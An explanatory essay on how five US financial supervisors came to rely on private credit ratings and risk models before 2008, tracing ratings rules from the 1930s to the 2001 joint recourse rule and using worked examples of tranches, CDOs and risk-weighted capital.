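# How US financial supervisors came to share credit ratings and risk models before 2008

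## Who supervised which firms, and what a capital requirement does

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, five federal agencies shared the supervision of American banks, thrifts (savings institutions specialising in home loans) and investment banks. They were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Part of their job was to see that each firm had enough of its owners' money at stake to survive losses, which required a measure of how risky the firm's assets were. For mortgage securities, which are bonds that pay out of pools of home loans, they relied largely on two privately produced measures. One was the credit rating, a private agency's graded opinion, from AAA downwards, of how likely a borrower is to repay a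 debt. The other was value-at-risk (VaR), a firm's own estimate of the loss that its portfolio has only a small stated chance, such as 1%, of exceeding over a stated period.

Many of the ratings turned out to be far too high, and the losses reached commercial banks, investment banks and at least one giant insurer. Several supervisors ought to have been safer than one. Suppose that each of three supervisors, working alone, would miss a given danger one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same credit rating, they miss it every time the rating is wrong. A risk that several overseers miss together because they depend on the same flawed input or belief is called a common blind spot. Why did the supervisors not check mortgage securities independently?

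US financial supervisors' reliance on credit ratings and risk models differed by agency and by rule. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule* (2001), a joint press release, announced that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the OTS had adopted a rule tying bank capital for these exposures to credit ratings. The SEC, which had its own capital rule for securities firms, was not a party to the rule.

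### Five agencies and a choice of charter

Congress built this structure piece by piece, mostly after crises. It created the OCC in 1863 to charter and oversee national banks, the Federal Reserve in 1913 after a run of financial panics, and the FDIC and the SEC during the Depression. It added the OTS in 1989, after more than 1,000 thrifts had failed, costing the deposit insurance funds about $100 billion. This history comes from *Financial Regulation* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

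A bank's charter, the licence under which it operated, determined which agency supervised it. Many banks were owned by a holding company, which often owned other businesses too and had its own supervisor. The counts below are for 2005 and come from GAO's *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), an earlier review of how the agencies oversaw whole corporate groups.

| Agency | Firms it supervised directly | Parent companies it supervised |
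| --- | --- | --- |
| OCC | 1,933 national banks | none |
| Federal Reserve | 907 state-chartered banks that were members of the Federal Reserve System | 5,154 bank holding companies |
| FDIC | 5,245 other state-chartered banks | none |
| OTS | 866 thrifts | 476 thrift holding companies |
| SEC | about 6,300 broker-dealers, together with the industry's self-regulatory bodies | 5 investment-bank groups |

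A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account. The FDIC's reach was wider than its row shows, because as deposit insurer it also had backup powers to examine any bank or thrift it insured and take enforcement action there. The counts also give little indication of how assets were distributed. At the end of 2005, 21 large banking groups controlled 62% of all US banking assets. In those groups, the OCC was the most likely supervisor of the main bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company.

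Firms had some choice of supervisor. A commercial bank chose its federal supervisor by choosing its charter. The five big investment banks got a choice in 2004, when the European Union began requiring foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group. They could set up a bank and come under the Federal Reserve, own a thrift and come under the OTS, or join a new voluntary program at the SEC. All five chose the SEC. The OTS also supervised those that owned thrifts, including Merrill Lynch. GAO found in 2007 that the SEC and OTS had no effective mechanism for dividing the work on such firms or settling who was accountable.

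People had argued about this arrangement for years. *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary staff draft from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the commissioners had not approved, sets out the objections: banks could shop for the most lenient regulator, and two supervisors at one firm could leave gaps as well as duplicate each other's work. Defenders replied that two supervisors were more likely to find important problems at a large, complex firm, and that separate charters let supervisors specialise. The first of these defences holds only if the second supervisor examines different things from the first, or examines the same things in a different way.

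### What each supervisor could see at Citigroup

Citigroup illustrates how supervision overlapped within one group. The OCC (2010) charted the group's supervisors in an account of its own work prepared for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent holding company, Citigroup Inc. The OCC supervised Citibank, N.A., a national bank with 49.5% of the group's assets in 2006. The SEC was the main supervisor of the American broker-dealer, Citigroup Global Markets. The OTS supervised a Citigroup thrift until the thrift merged into Citibank in October 2006.

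The OCC had the closest view of Citibank. About 50 of its examiners worked inside the bank full time, and economists from Washington helped them test its risk models. When examiners found a weakness, they could raise it with management as a "Matter Requiring Attention", and if that failed, they could begin formal enforcement. The OCC also instructed examiners in its handbook to consider risks from the bank's sister companies, but the law restricted its power to examine the broker-dealer and the parent's other non-bank companies.

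The Federal Reserve oversaw the whole group and could set capital requirements for the parent. But the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers combine under one parent, limited its authority to examine subsidiaries that the SEC or state insurance regulators supervised, to demand reports from them or to set their capital. For the banks in a group, the Act required it to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on the work of the other bank supervisors. People called this arrangement "Fed-Lite". The Federal Reserve could still step in if it had reasonable cause to believe that a subsidiary's activities posed a material risk to an affiliated bank, but a high credit rating would rarely give it such cause.

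The SEC checked that the broker-dealer held enough capital to meet the claims of customers and creditors, and it could bring enforcement cases for fraud and other breaches of securities law. Its tradition differed from that of the bank supervisors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom?*, federal securities regulation rests on disclosure, and the SEC generally has no authority to prevent excessive risk taking. The SEC deferred to the Federal Reserve at the parent level when the parent was a bank holding company, as at Citigroup.

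Other agencies supervised their firms less closely. The SEC assigned three analysts to each of the five investment banks in its voluntary program. Each analyst covered at least two firms, and none worked on site, though they met the firms' senior risk managers at least monthly. Because the program was voluntary, breaking its rules was not in itself an offence. The SEC could add conditions or raise a multiplier in a firm's capital calculation, and its ultimate sanction was to remove the firm from the program. The OTS had stronger legal powers over the parent companies of thrifts, including the insurer AIG, but it asked them to hold a "prudential" amount of capital and set no fixed requirement. The FDIC kept staff permanently at six of the largest banking groups where the OCC supervised the main bank. No agency was responsible for assessing risk across the whole financial system.

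During the 1990s the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the other federal banking agencies all moved to what they called risk-focused examination. Instead of going through a bank's assets at fixed intervals, examiners concentrated on its main risks and the systems it used to control them. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed that this approach "relies extensively on banks' internal risk-management systems". Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1999 that as those systems improved, examiners should stop duplicating the bank's own work and give it feedback instead. A few dozen examiners cannot re-value a trillion-dollar balance sheet, which is a clear reason to rely on the bank's work, but the drawback is that supervisors then start from the bank's own assessment of its risks.

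### What a capital requirement does

A bank pays for its assets partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Losses fall on capital first, so depositors and other lenders are safe until it has gone. A capital requirement is the minimum loss-absorbing funding of this kind that a firm must hold against its assets. For American banks the basic figure was 8%, but the bank applied it only after multiplying each asset by a risk weight, the percentage of the asset's value that counts in the calculation. For $100 of assets:

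- at a 100% risk weight, $100 × 100% × 8% = $8 of capital;
- at a 50% risk weight, $100 × 50% × 8% = $4 of capital.

With $8 of capital, a bank can hold $100 of assets at the 100% weight or $200 at the 50% weight. If both kinds earn the same margin over the cost of borrowing, the low-weighted assets earn the shareholders about twice as much. That is reasonable if those assets are half as risky. If they are not, the bank has doubled its assets on the same capital, within the rules, and a 4% loss on the $200 would use up all of that capital. So who picks the weight, and on what evidence, matters a great deal. For example, before the 2001 rule a bank held at least $4 against $100 of the top-rated securities, and afterwards $1.60 (Miller 2018, *The Recourse Rule*).

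Risk weights determined the capital required for the banking book, which was everything a bank did not hold for trading. A bank could use its own VaR model to calculate the capital required for its trading book.

Supervisors also had a cruder measure that used neither credit ratings nor risk models. This was the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk. To count as "well capitalized", a bank needed a leverage ratio of at least 5%, total capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets, and at least 6% in Tier 1, the stricter category that is mostly shareholders' equity. At the end of 2006 Citibank was well above both risk-weighted thresholds, with 12.4% in total capital and 8.3% in Tier 1. But the OCC lowered its own rating of the bank's capital because the leverage ratio had been falling. Around the same time, the rating agency Moody's gave the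 bank its highest grade, Aaa. So at least one supervisor acted on a measure that did not depend on credit ratings or models, though it only lowered a supervisory rating.

### How home loans became tranches, and tranches became CDOs

Securitization turns loans into bonds. An arranger, often an investment bank, collects home loans into a pool and sells bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. If Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or Ginnie Mae guarantees the bonds, investors need not worry much about whether the borrowers pay. Private-label mortgage securities have no guarantee from a government agency or government-sponsored enterprise, so buyers depend on the loans themselves. These securities grew from 22% of new mortgage securities in 2003 to 46% in 2004 and 55% in 2005, according to figures compiled by GAO.

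Instead of a guarantee, the arranger protected some investors at the expense of others. It cut the bonds into tranches, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. For example, a hypothetical $100 million pool of home loans might have a bottom tranche of $2 million, a middle tranche of $8 million and a senior tranche of $90 million. The bottom tranche takes the first $2 million of losses. If losses reach $6 million, the bottom tranche is wiped out and the middle one has lost $4 million, half its value. The senior holders lose nothing until losses exceed $10 million, so an AAA rating for their tranche is at least a plausible opinion.

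Middle tranches were harder to sell on those terms, and here the arranger could repeat the trick. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a securitization of other debts, in this period mostly lower-rated mortgage tranches. Suppose a CDO buys the $8 million middle tranche from each of ten such pools, $80 million in all, and issues slices of its own: $8 million at the bottom, $12 million in the middle and $60 million at the top. If one pool has a bad year and loses $6 million while the rest lose $2 million or less, the CDO loses $4 million, and its bottom slice absorbs all of it. The top slice looks very safe. The picture changes if all ten pools go bad together:

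| Loss on every $100 million pool | Loss on each pool's $90 million senior tranche | Loss on the CDO's $60 million top slice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | none | none |
| $6 million | none | $20 million (a third) |
| $10 million | none | $60 million (all of it) |

The top slice of the CDO and the senior tranche of an ordinary pool could carry the same AAA rating, but they were different kinds of asset. The CDO's safety depended on the assumption that home loans in different pools would not go bad at the same time. Anyone who took the rating as given also accepted that assumption, usually without realizing it. Many CDOs also had a super-senior tranche, which ranked above the AAA slice and took losses last.

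Citigroup had large exposures of this kind, which arose through affiliates supervised by three different agencies. Its broker-dealer, supervised by the SEC, packaged mortgage securities into CDOs, and a second affiliate, supervised by the Federal Reserve, held some of the assets during the process. The CDOs raised part of their money by selling short-term commercial paper that was super-senior, meaning it ranked first for repayment. To make the paper attractive, Citibank, supervised by the OCC, issued "liquidity puts", which were promises to provide the funding itself if investors stopped renewing the paper. Investors stopped in 2007, and Citibank took on $25 billion of super-senior exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

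OCC examiners were not free to examine the companies that assembled these CDOs, so they had no direct knowledge of the underlying loans and relied on the ratings instead. The OCC said the puts were considered low-risk because the ratings were high and because banks routinely gave similar support to other vehicles. Meanwhile, riskier subprime loans had replaced much of the better collateral used in the early deals, but the top ratings did not change.

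The OCC wrote this after the losses, when it had reason to stress the limits of its authority. But those limits do not explain one case in its own account. Citibank's London branch, which the OCC did supervise, built up about $6 billion of super-senior exposure through credit derivatives, mostly in 2006 and early 2007. Examiners reviewed the trading desk in the first quarter of 2007 and judged the risk high, but the position was already large by then. The slices the branch held were rated AAA or were senior to slices that were.

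## How private credit ratings entered the rules of each regulator

By the time OCC examiners reviewed Citibank's London desk in 2007, American bank supervisors had been using credit ratings for more than 75 years. John Moody introduced his ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds, and for about two decades they were only information that investors could buy. From 1930, one regulator after another gave ratings legal effect, usually to solve a fairly narrow problem of its own.

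### The bond rules of the 1930s

The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, traced the first official use of credit ratings to 1930, when the Federal Reserve Banks began consulting them as they examined member banks' bonds. Gustav Osterhus of the New York Reserve Bank devised a way to reduce a whole portfolio to a single number, weighted by rating. In September 1931 the OCC ruled that a national bank could carry a bond on its books at cost if it was rated BBB or better, but had to write off part of the value of any lower-rated bond. A rating of BBB or better therefore protected a bank's reported capital when the bond's market price fell.

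In February 1936 the OCC turned this accounting rule into a ban on banks buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A note to the ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of those words. If there was doubt about a bond, banks needed support from at least two manuals to buy it. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not meet this standard. State-chartered banks in the Federal Reserve System were subject to the same limits.

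Bankers protested, with the Missouri Bankers Association calling the delegation of judgment to rating agencies "unprecedented in our history and wholly unwarranted by their records in the past". Others warned that ratings described past performance and would give banks a false sense of security. The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, answered that May that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments, and that his office had no intention of handing that responsibility to the rating services. Issuers nevertheless started getting ratings before they sold bonds, whereas previously the agencies had rated bonds only after issue. Gilbert Harold, who studied the ratings business a few years later, predicted that institutions confined to the highest grades would look for better returns elsewhere, such as in real estate mortgages.

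### From a broker-dealer rule to everyone's rule

Regulators added little of importance between 1940 and the early 1970s. In 1975, the SEC revised its net capital rule for broker-dealers. Under this rule, a firm calculating its capital deducts a percentage of the market value of its securities, known as a haircut, as a cushion against falling prices. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) explains that investment-grade bonds, those in the top four rating grades, got a smaller haircut because they were typically easier to sell and less volatile. The SEC accepted ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, a category it created solely for this calculation.

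Other rule-makers found the category convenient, and so did the SEC itself.

| Agency | Rule | Year | What a high rating allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCC | Ruling on bond values | 1931 | A national bank could carry the bond at cost |
| OCC | Ruling on investment securities | 1936 | A national bank could buy the bond |
| SEC | Net capital rule | 1975 | A broker-dealer took a smaller haircut |
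| Congress | Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act | 1984 | The bond could qualify in law as a "mortgage related security" (top two grades) |
| Congress, for thrifts | Amendment to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act | 1989 | A thrift could treat a corporate bond as a permitted, investment-grade holding (top four grades) |
| SEC | Amended money-market-fund rule | 1991 | A fund could hold the paper without the 5% limit on second-tier paper |
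| State insurance regulators | Capital factors of their national association | in force by 1997 | An insurer held less capital against the bond |

In 2001 the four banking agencies added the capital that banks held against securitization tranches.

The money-market-fund rule is a strange case because the SEC tightened its rating limits after ratings had failed. These funds are cash-like investments that try to keep a stable price of $1 a share, and in the late 1980s they held about half their assets in commercial paper, the short-term debt of companies. Between 1989 and 1991 eight issuers defaulted on $883 million of paper, and according to Partnoy all eight had high ratings. The SEC proposed amendments in 1990, after the first of these defaults, and limited a fund to 5% of its assets in paper below the top rating tier and 1% in any one issuer of that paper. It also kept the requirement that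 the fund's adviser decide independently that each security carried minimal credit risk.

State insurance regulators used ratings through their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It sorted bonds into six classes that followed the NRSROs' grades, and each class had its own capital factor. On $100 million of bonds, an insurer needed $300,000 of capital if the rating was A- or better, $1 million in the BBB range, $2 million in the BB range and $30 million if the bonds were in or near default. An insurer that bought A- bonds instead of AAA bonds, presumably for a higher yield, needed no extra capital.

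### How an agency became an NRSRO

The SEC never defined "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" in its rules. Its staff decided in 1975 that Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch qualified. For later applicants, the staff issued "no-action letters", which promised not to recommend enforcement against broker-dealers that used the applicant's ratings in their capital calculations. The staff looked at an agency's finances, staffing, procedures and independence from the companies it rated, but the most important test was whether the main users of ratings in the United States already regarded the agency as credible and reliable.

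That test hindered new agencies, which needed users to get NRSRO status but had trouble winning them without it. The Justice Department told the SEC in 1998 that the recognition requirement was a problematic barrier to entry in an already concentrated industry. Most witnesses at SEC hearings in 2002 disagreed that the category was a substantial barrier in itself, and some thought the market might support only two or three agencies. The SEC staff recognized four more agencies between 1982 and 1991, but mergers absorbed all of them, leaving only the original three by the end of 2000. A fourth, Dominion Bond Rating Service, joined them in February 2003.

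The test relied on market acceptance, which reflected a reputation that an agency had earned mostly by rating companies and governments. The staff did not require a separate record in mortgage securities or CDOs. An agency with decades of experience in railroad and industrial bonds could therefore rate a new kind of security, and that rating had the same legal effect as its ratings of those bonds.

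### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions. By the mid-1970s the largest agencies had begun charging the issuers, the companies and vehicles whose debt they rated. According to the SEC, they did so because they had difficulty keeping ratings from non-subscribers and because users wanted more thorough analysis, which was more expensive. By 2002 issuers supplied about 90% of revenue at Moody's and Fitch. Fees rose with the size of the debt issue.

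An agency that depends on issuers' fees has a reason to please them. The agencies said that their reputation was worth more than any one customer, that a single issuer typically brought in less than 1% of revenue, and that they did not tie analysts' pay to fees from the companies they rated. Most participants in the 2002 hearings accepted that the agencies had managed this conflict of interest reasonably well.

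This defence is fairly convincing for an industrial company that issues bonds occasionally. It is weaker for mortgage securities, where the same few investment banks arranged deal after deal. The SEC noted in a footnote to its report that a few large firms underwrote much of the bond market, and that an agency might favour an underwriter's clients in return for future business. Such an arranger could matter far more to an agency than the 1% figure suggests.

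### Information or permission?

Partnoy argued that by the 1990s ratings gave investors less and less information beyond what was already in market prices, yet the agencies were more prosperous than ever. His explanation was that they had begun selling regulatory licences. When a rule gives a bond better treatment because of its rating, the rating works as a valuable legal permission issued by a private firm.

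He illustrated the idea with a hypothetical company that grades meat. At first, buyers pay for its grades because the grades are accurate, and the company loses their trust and money if it passes bad meat. Then the government allows people to buy only meat that an approved grader has marked Grade A. The grade is now worth paying for even if it contains no information, because nobody can buy meat without it. The company can approve meat full of fat and filler as long as it keeps its government approval, and it can also charge more if there are only a few approved graders.

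Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, had made much the same complaint in 1995, even though Moody's was benefiting greatly from the rules. His example was an insurer that wants high-yielding bonds without the high capital charge. If an agency gives the bonds a generous rating, the agency and the investment bank collect fees, the issuer sells its debt and the insurer can hold less capital. McGuire said that nobody is misled, because the "insurance companies know exactly what they are doing".

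Lawrence White, an economist who sat on the board of the federal thrift regulator from 1986 to 1989, argued in *Markets* (2010) that regulators had outsourced their judgments about the safety of bonds to the rating agencies. In his account, this pushed three firms to the centre of the bond market and virtually guaranteed that any mistakes they made would have serious consequences. White told a Senate committee in 2009 that regulation had given the agencies' opinions "the force of law". While Partnoy's theory is mainly about why ratings might get worse, White's argument applies even if the agencies are honest and careful, because an innocent error would still reach every institution bound by rules that used the ratings.

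There is good evidence that investors would have wanted ratings even without the rules. Agencies sold ratings for two decades before the Federal Reserve Banks began using them, and the New York Stock Exchange used them for its own haircuts before the SEC did. White himself pointed out that smaller lenders may lack the expertise to analyse borrowers and will turn to outside specialists. Mutual funds and broker-dealers told the SEC in 2002 that ratings were one of several inputs to their own analysis. The number of issuers and the complexity of securities also increased as the agencies grew after 1975, so that growth alone does not show that the rules were responsible.

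The closest thing to a test is a study of the 1991 money-fund rule by two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, which Partnoy used as evidence for his theory. They found that funds' holdings of second-tier paper collapsed:

| Period | Second-tier paper held by money funds | Share of fund assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 1989 | $24.7 billion | 8.22% |
| First half of 1990 | $13.8 billion | 4.24% |
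| December 1990 | $6.0 billion | 1.30% |
| December 1991 | $23 million | 0.01% |

The extra yield on second-tier paper rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991. Crabbe and Post acknowledged that a recession and the defaults may have contributed, but concluded that the rule had significantly reduced the supply of credit to medium-grade companies.

The first fall in the table, of more than 40%, came before the SEC published its proposal in July 1990 and looks like ordinary fear after the defaults. The 5% limit alone also cannot explain why funds went on to sell almost everything, since they were on average well under it by December 1990. Concern about bad publicity may be part of the answer. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than Partnoy's: the rule added to the value of a top rating, but investors also had a real demand for ratings. Partnoy also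 compares the US with Europe, where there were no American-style rules and companies often did without ratings. This is some evidence for his view, but those companies borrowed mainly in their home markets, where investors may have known them already.

The reply also misses part of the argument. Investor demand can explain why ratings existed, but not how a capital rule changes the response to a rating that investors distrust. An investor who wants only information will ignore a rating that looks too generous, or demand a higher yield, but an insurer with the same doubts still gets the lower capital charge and so has a reason to prefer the generous rating. I think this is the strongest part of Partnoy's case, and it holds even if ratings have some value.

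### What the 2006 Act let the SEC supervise

The SEC had worried for years about its dependence on the agencies. It asked for comments on the NRSRO system in 1994 and proposed a formal definition in 1997, but never acted on the proposal. The agencies still rated Enron, an energy company, a good credit risk four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. When SEC staff examined the three NRSROs in 2002, the agencies claimed that the record-keeping rules for investment advisers did not cover their rating business and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech shielded some documents. In *Rating Agencies and the Use of Credit Ratings* (2003), the SEC asked whether it should drop ratings from its rules, and perhaps use firms' internal ratings or market yields instead. The paper also recorded doubts about whether the SEC had the legal power to regulate the agencies.

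The *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* gave the SEC clear but limited power over rating agencies. It replaced no-action letters with registration, which was open to agencies that had been in business for at least three years. Agencies without a no-action letter also needed written support from at least ten large institutional investors. A registered agency had to publish its methods and performance statistics, appoint a compliance officer and manage its conflicts of interest. The SEC could write rules on those conflicts, including those created by issuers' fees, and could ban abusive practices such as threatening to lower a rating unless the issuer bought other services. It could also suspend an agency, revoke its registration, or act against it for issuing ratings in material breach of its own stated procedures.

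But the Act barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. If an agency's published method assumed that home loans in different parts of the country would rarely default at the same time, the SEC could punish the agency for departing from that method but not for adopting it. One argument for the restriction was that a method approved by government might have led all the agencies to make the same mistakes. Many of those who wrote to the SEC in 1994 had also feared that official oversight would interfere with the agencies' judgment.

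The Act gave the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OTS no part in supervising the rating firms. The SEC only had to notify the federal agencies whose rules used the term NRSRO about the new system. Bank supervisors could still stop accepting ratings, but no agency that used them was responsible for checking how the firms produced them. The registration system took effect by late June 2007, the same year that Citibank had to honour its liquidity puts.

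## The 2001 joint rule that set bank capital by credit rating

On 29 November 2001 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OTS published a joint rule that changed how much capital banks and thrifts needed for securitizations. The rule relied mainly on the ratings-based approach, which set the risk weight of a securitization tranche by its credit rating. Since the 1930s ratings had affected which bonds a bank could buy and at what value it could carry them, and now they also affected how much borrowed money it could use to hold them.

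Much of *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, deals with how much capital a bank needs when it has sold its loans but still bears some of the losses on them. The regulators turned to credit ratings while trying to solve this problem.

### Equal risks, unequal capital

When a bank sells a pool of its own loans and agrees to cover some of the losses, regulators call the arrangement recourse. If it agrees to cover losses on loans it never owned, they call it a direct credit substitute. The two can carry the same economic risk, but before 2002 their capital requirements were often very different.

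Suppose a bank covered the first $20 of losses on $100 of loans with a 100% risk weight. If the bank had sold those loans itself, it needed $8 of capital against the whole $100. If the loans came from someone else, it needed only $1.60 against the $20 it had promised. Banks exploited this difference through conduits, off-balance-sheet vehicles that buy assets with money raised by issuing short-term commercial paper, usually with a bank's backing. The conduit lent to companies, and the bank guaranteed its first losses. The bank needed much less capital than if it had made the loans and sold them with recourse, though it bore virtually the same risk.

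The regulators' rules also differed from one another. If a bank bought a $10 million tranche that took losses before $85 million of more senior tranches, all backed by loans with a 100% risk weight, it needed capital against the $10 million, or $0.8 million. A thrift that bought the same tranche generally needed capital against the full $95 million, or $7.6 million, because the OTS treated the buyer as if it also owned the senior tranches it protected.

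None of the old standards properly adjusted capital requirements for a tranche's place in the order of losses. The four regulators therefore had good reason to measure each tranche's risk, and they wanted to treat the same risk the same way.

### From the 1994 notice to the final rule

The regulators first suggested using ratings in a joint notice in May 1994. They quickly finished only the part of that project that Congress had ordered, a rule that normally limited the required capital for loans sold with recourse to the most that the bank could lose under its contract. In November 1997 they made a fuller proposal to use ratings. The version in OCC (1997) still left open "certain other alternative approaches", including one based on historical losses.

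By March 2000 the regulators had dropped that option and two others, after commenters raised many concerns. In *Risk-Based Capital Standards; Recourse and Direct Credit Substitutes*, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS argued that they preferred ratings because they were relatively objective, widely used and already relied on by investors. The agencies acknowledged that using ratings to set capital had drawbacks, and agreed with commenters that ratings were most useful for publicly traded securities that would have been rated anyway.

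In September 2000, the regulators issued a separate proposal on the riskiest pieces that banks kept after selling their loans. They received 32 comments on the March proposal and 34 on the September one, then merged the two. Federal Financial Analytics' *Recourse and Residual Capital Rules* (2001), a consultancy's briefing for bank finance officers, called the result "long-pending".

In March 2000 the regulators proposed a capital charge for banks that sponsored revolving securitizations, such as those backed by credit card debts, if investors could be repaid early. Every commenter who addressed the charge opposed it, and the regulators dropped it, though they insisted that existing capital rules did not fully capture the risks. Commenters had less success against the new charges for the pieces of securitizations that banks kept.

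The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC belonged to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of national supervisors that had agreed an international capital standard in 1988. The committee's draft revisions of that standard, published in June 1999 and January 2001, also used outside credit ratings to set capital for securitizations. The three agencies described their rule as consistent with the drafts in many respects and planned to revisit it once the committee had finished. But they had raised the idea of using ratings five years before the first draft, so they did not simply copy it from Basel.

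A common standard made it harder for firms to gain by choosing one charter over another, and it removed some unjustifiable differences in capital requirements. But those differences had also limited how far one mistake could spread. A rating that was too high would now reduce capital requirements at national banks, state banks and thrifts at the same time and by the same formula.

### What each rating was worth

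Under the ratings-based approach, a bank multiplied the face amount of a tranche by a weight from a short table. The final column below applies the basic 8% requirement.

| Long-term rating | Risk weight | Capital for $100 held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| A | 50% | $4 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 |
| BB | 200% | $16 |
| B or lower, or unrated | Outside the method | Set by other provisions |

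A similar table covered the short-term ratings of commercial paper, with weights of 20%, 50% and 100% for the top three grades. These grades are broader than long-term ones. Moody's highest short-term grade, P-1, could correspond to a long-term rating from Aaa to A3. Commercial paper could therefore get a 20% weight even if a long-term tranche of the same quality would have been rated A and weighted at 50%.

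A "traded" tranche needed only one rating. A tranche counted as traded if, when it was rated, there was a reasonable expectation that outside investors might soon buy it, or outside lenders might soon accept it in a transaction, in reliance on that rating. An untraded tranche needed at least two public ratings, based on the same criteria as ratings of traded securities. Every long-term rating of a tranche had to be BB or better. If ratings differed, the lowest one determined the risk weight.

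Under the March 2000 proposal, a bank could have used the highest rating on a traded tranche. A few commenters warned that this would encourage "rating-shopping", in which an issuer looks for the most generous agency, and the regulators switched to the lowest rating. The change was sensible, but an arranger could get round it by sounding out several agencies and hiring only the most favourable, so that the tranche had just one rating.

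Banks also had to use the new rating whenever an agency changed one. If an agency cut a tranche from AAA to BB, the capital a bank had to hold against each $100 rose from $1.60 to $16, probably while the market price was also falling.

A bank could apply the rating of a traded tranche to an unrated one that ranked ahead of it in every respect, provided that the traded tranche lasted at least as long and the bank satisfied its supervisor that this was appropriate. This reasoning is sound, but it allowed a super-senior tranche of a CDO to get the 20% weight although no agency had rated it. Any error in the AAA rating of the tranche below therefore carried over to the super-senior tranche.

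The low weights applied to securitizations and similar credit exposures but not to ordinary corporate bonds. A bank that bought $100 of bonds from an AAA-rated industrial company still needed $8 of capital, because claims on private companies generally kept a 100% weight. It needed only $1.60 for $100 of AAA mortgage securities. A bank that trusted both ratings equally therefore had a strong reason to prefer the mortgage securities.

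### How large the cut was

The size of the reduction depends on a security's earlier risk weight. Miller, in a study of the rule, takes the earlier weight for private-label mortgage securities to be 100%. In that case, the capital required on $100 of AAA tranches would have fallen from $8 to $1.60, or 80%.

Some mortgage securities already had a 50% weight before the 2001 rule. A footnote in the rule mentions the existing practice of weighting them on a "pass-through" basis, meaning that the security took the weight of the home loans behind it. The footnote excludes only "stripped" securities, which separate the borrowers' interest payments from their repayments of principal. For a security that had qualified for the 50% weight, required capital fell from $4 to $1.60 per $100, a cut of 60%.

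Thrifts had a different starting point from banks. The OTS already allowed a 20% risk weight for certain high-quality stripped mortgage securities, and until 2001 its rules included a special category of "high quality mortgage related securities". The new rule may therefore have changed little for some thrift holdings. A single figure for the whole industry would be misleading, although for banks the reduction on AAA and AA tranches was large from either starting weight.

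### One pool of loans and one CDO

A hypothetical pool of home loans shows the table's effect. A bank that owns $100 million of the loans at the 50% weight needs $4 million of capital. Suppose an arranger then cuts the same loans into tranches.

| Piece of the pool | Amount | Risk weight | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA and AA | $92 million | 20% | $1.47 million |
| A | $4 million | 50% | $0.16 million |
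| BBB | $2 million | 100% | $0.16 million |
| BB | $1 million | 200% | $0.16 million |
| Unrated residual | $1 million | Dollar for dollar | $1 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $2.95 million |

The borrowers, houses and likely losses are unchanged, but a bank that held every tranche would need about a quarter less capital. If the loans then lost $4 million, the required capital would just cover the loss at a bank holding the whole loans, but would fall more than $1 million short at a bank holding all the tranches.

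Most buyers did not want every piece. A bank that bought only the top $92 million needed $1.47 million of capital and lost nothing until losses on the pool passed $8 million. The argument for the low weight is that the holder of the top piece has this cushion and the owner of whole loans does not. It is a good argument when the cushion is large compared with plausible losses, and the regulators left that judgment to the rating agencies.

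Under the same table, CDOs reduce required capital even more. A bank that holds $100 million of BBB mortgage tranches, like the $2 million one above but from many different pools, needs $8 million of capital. If an arranger instead puts those tranches into a CDO and sells the bank an $80 million tranche rated AAA, the bank needs $1.28 million.

Suppose the remaining $20 million consists of $10 million rated A, $5 million rated BBB and an unrated $5 million at the bottom. A bank that kept all the pieces would need $7.08 million in capital, not far below the original $8 million. So the big saving in this example depends on selling the lower pieces to someone else, perhaps a hedge fund with no bank capital requirement.

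The BBB tranche in the first example starts to lose money when losses on its pool pass $2 million, and is worthless at $4 million. If every pool behind the CDO lost 4%, the BBB tranches would be worthless, and so would the AAA tranche made from them. The bank would lose $80 million on a position that had required $1.28 million of capital. The ordinary $92 million tranche, which had the same 20% risk weight, would lose nothing.

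### Dollar-for-dollar capital at the bottom

The regulators were much stricter about residual interests, the stakes a bank keeps on its balance sheet after selling loans. These absorb more than their share of the losses on the loans, often the first losses. A bank had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of residual interest that did not qualify for the ratings-based approach.

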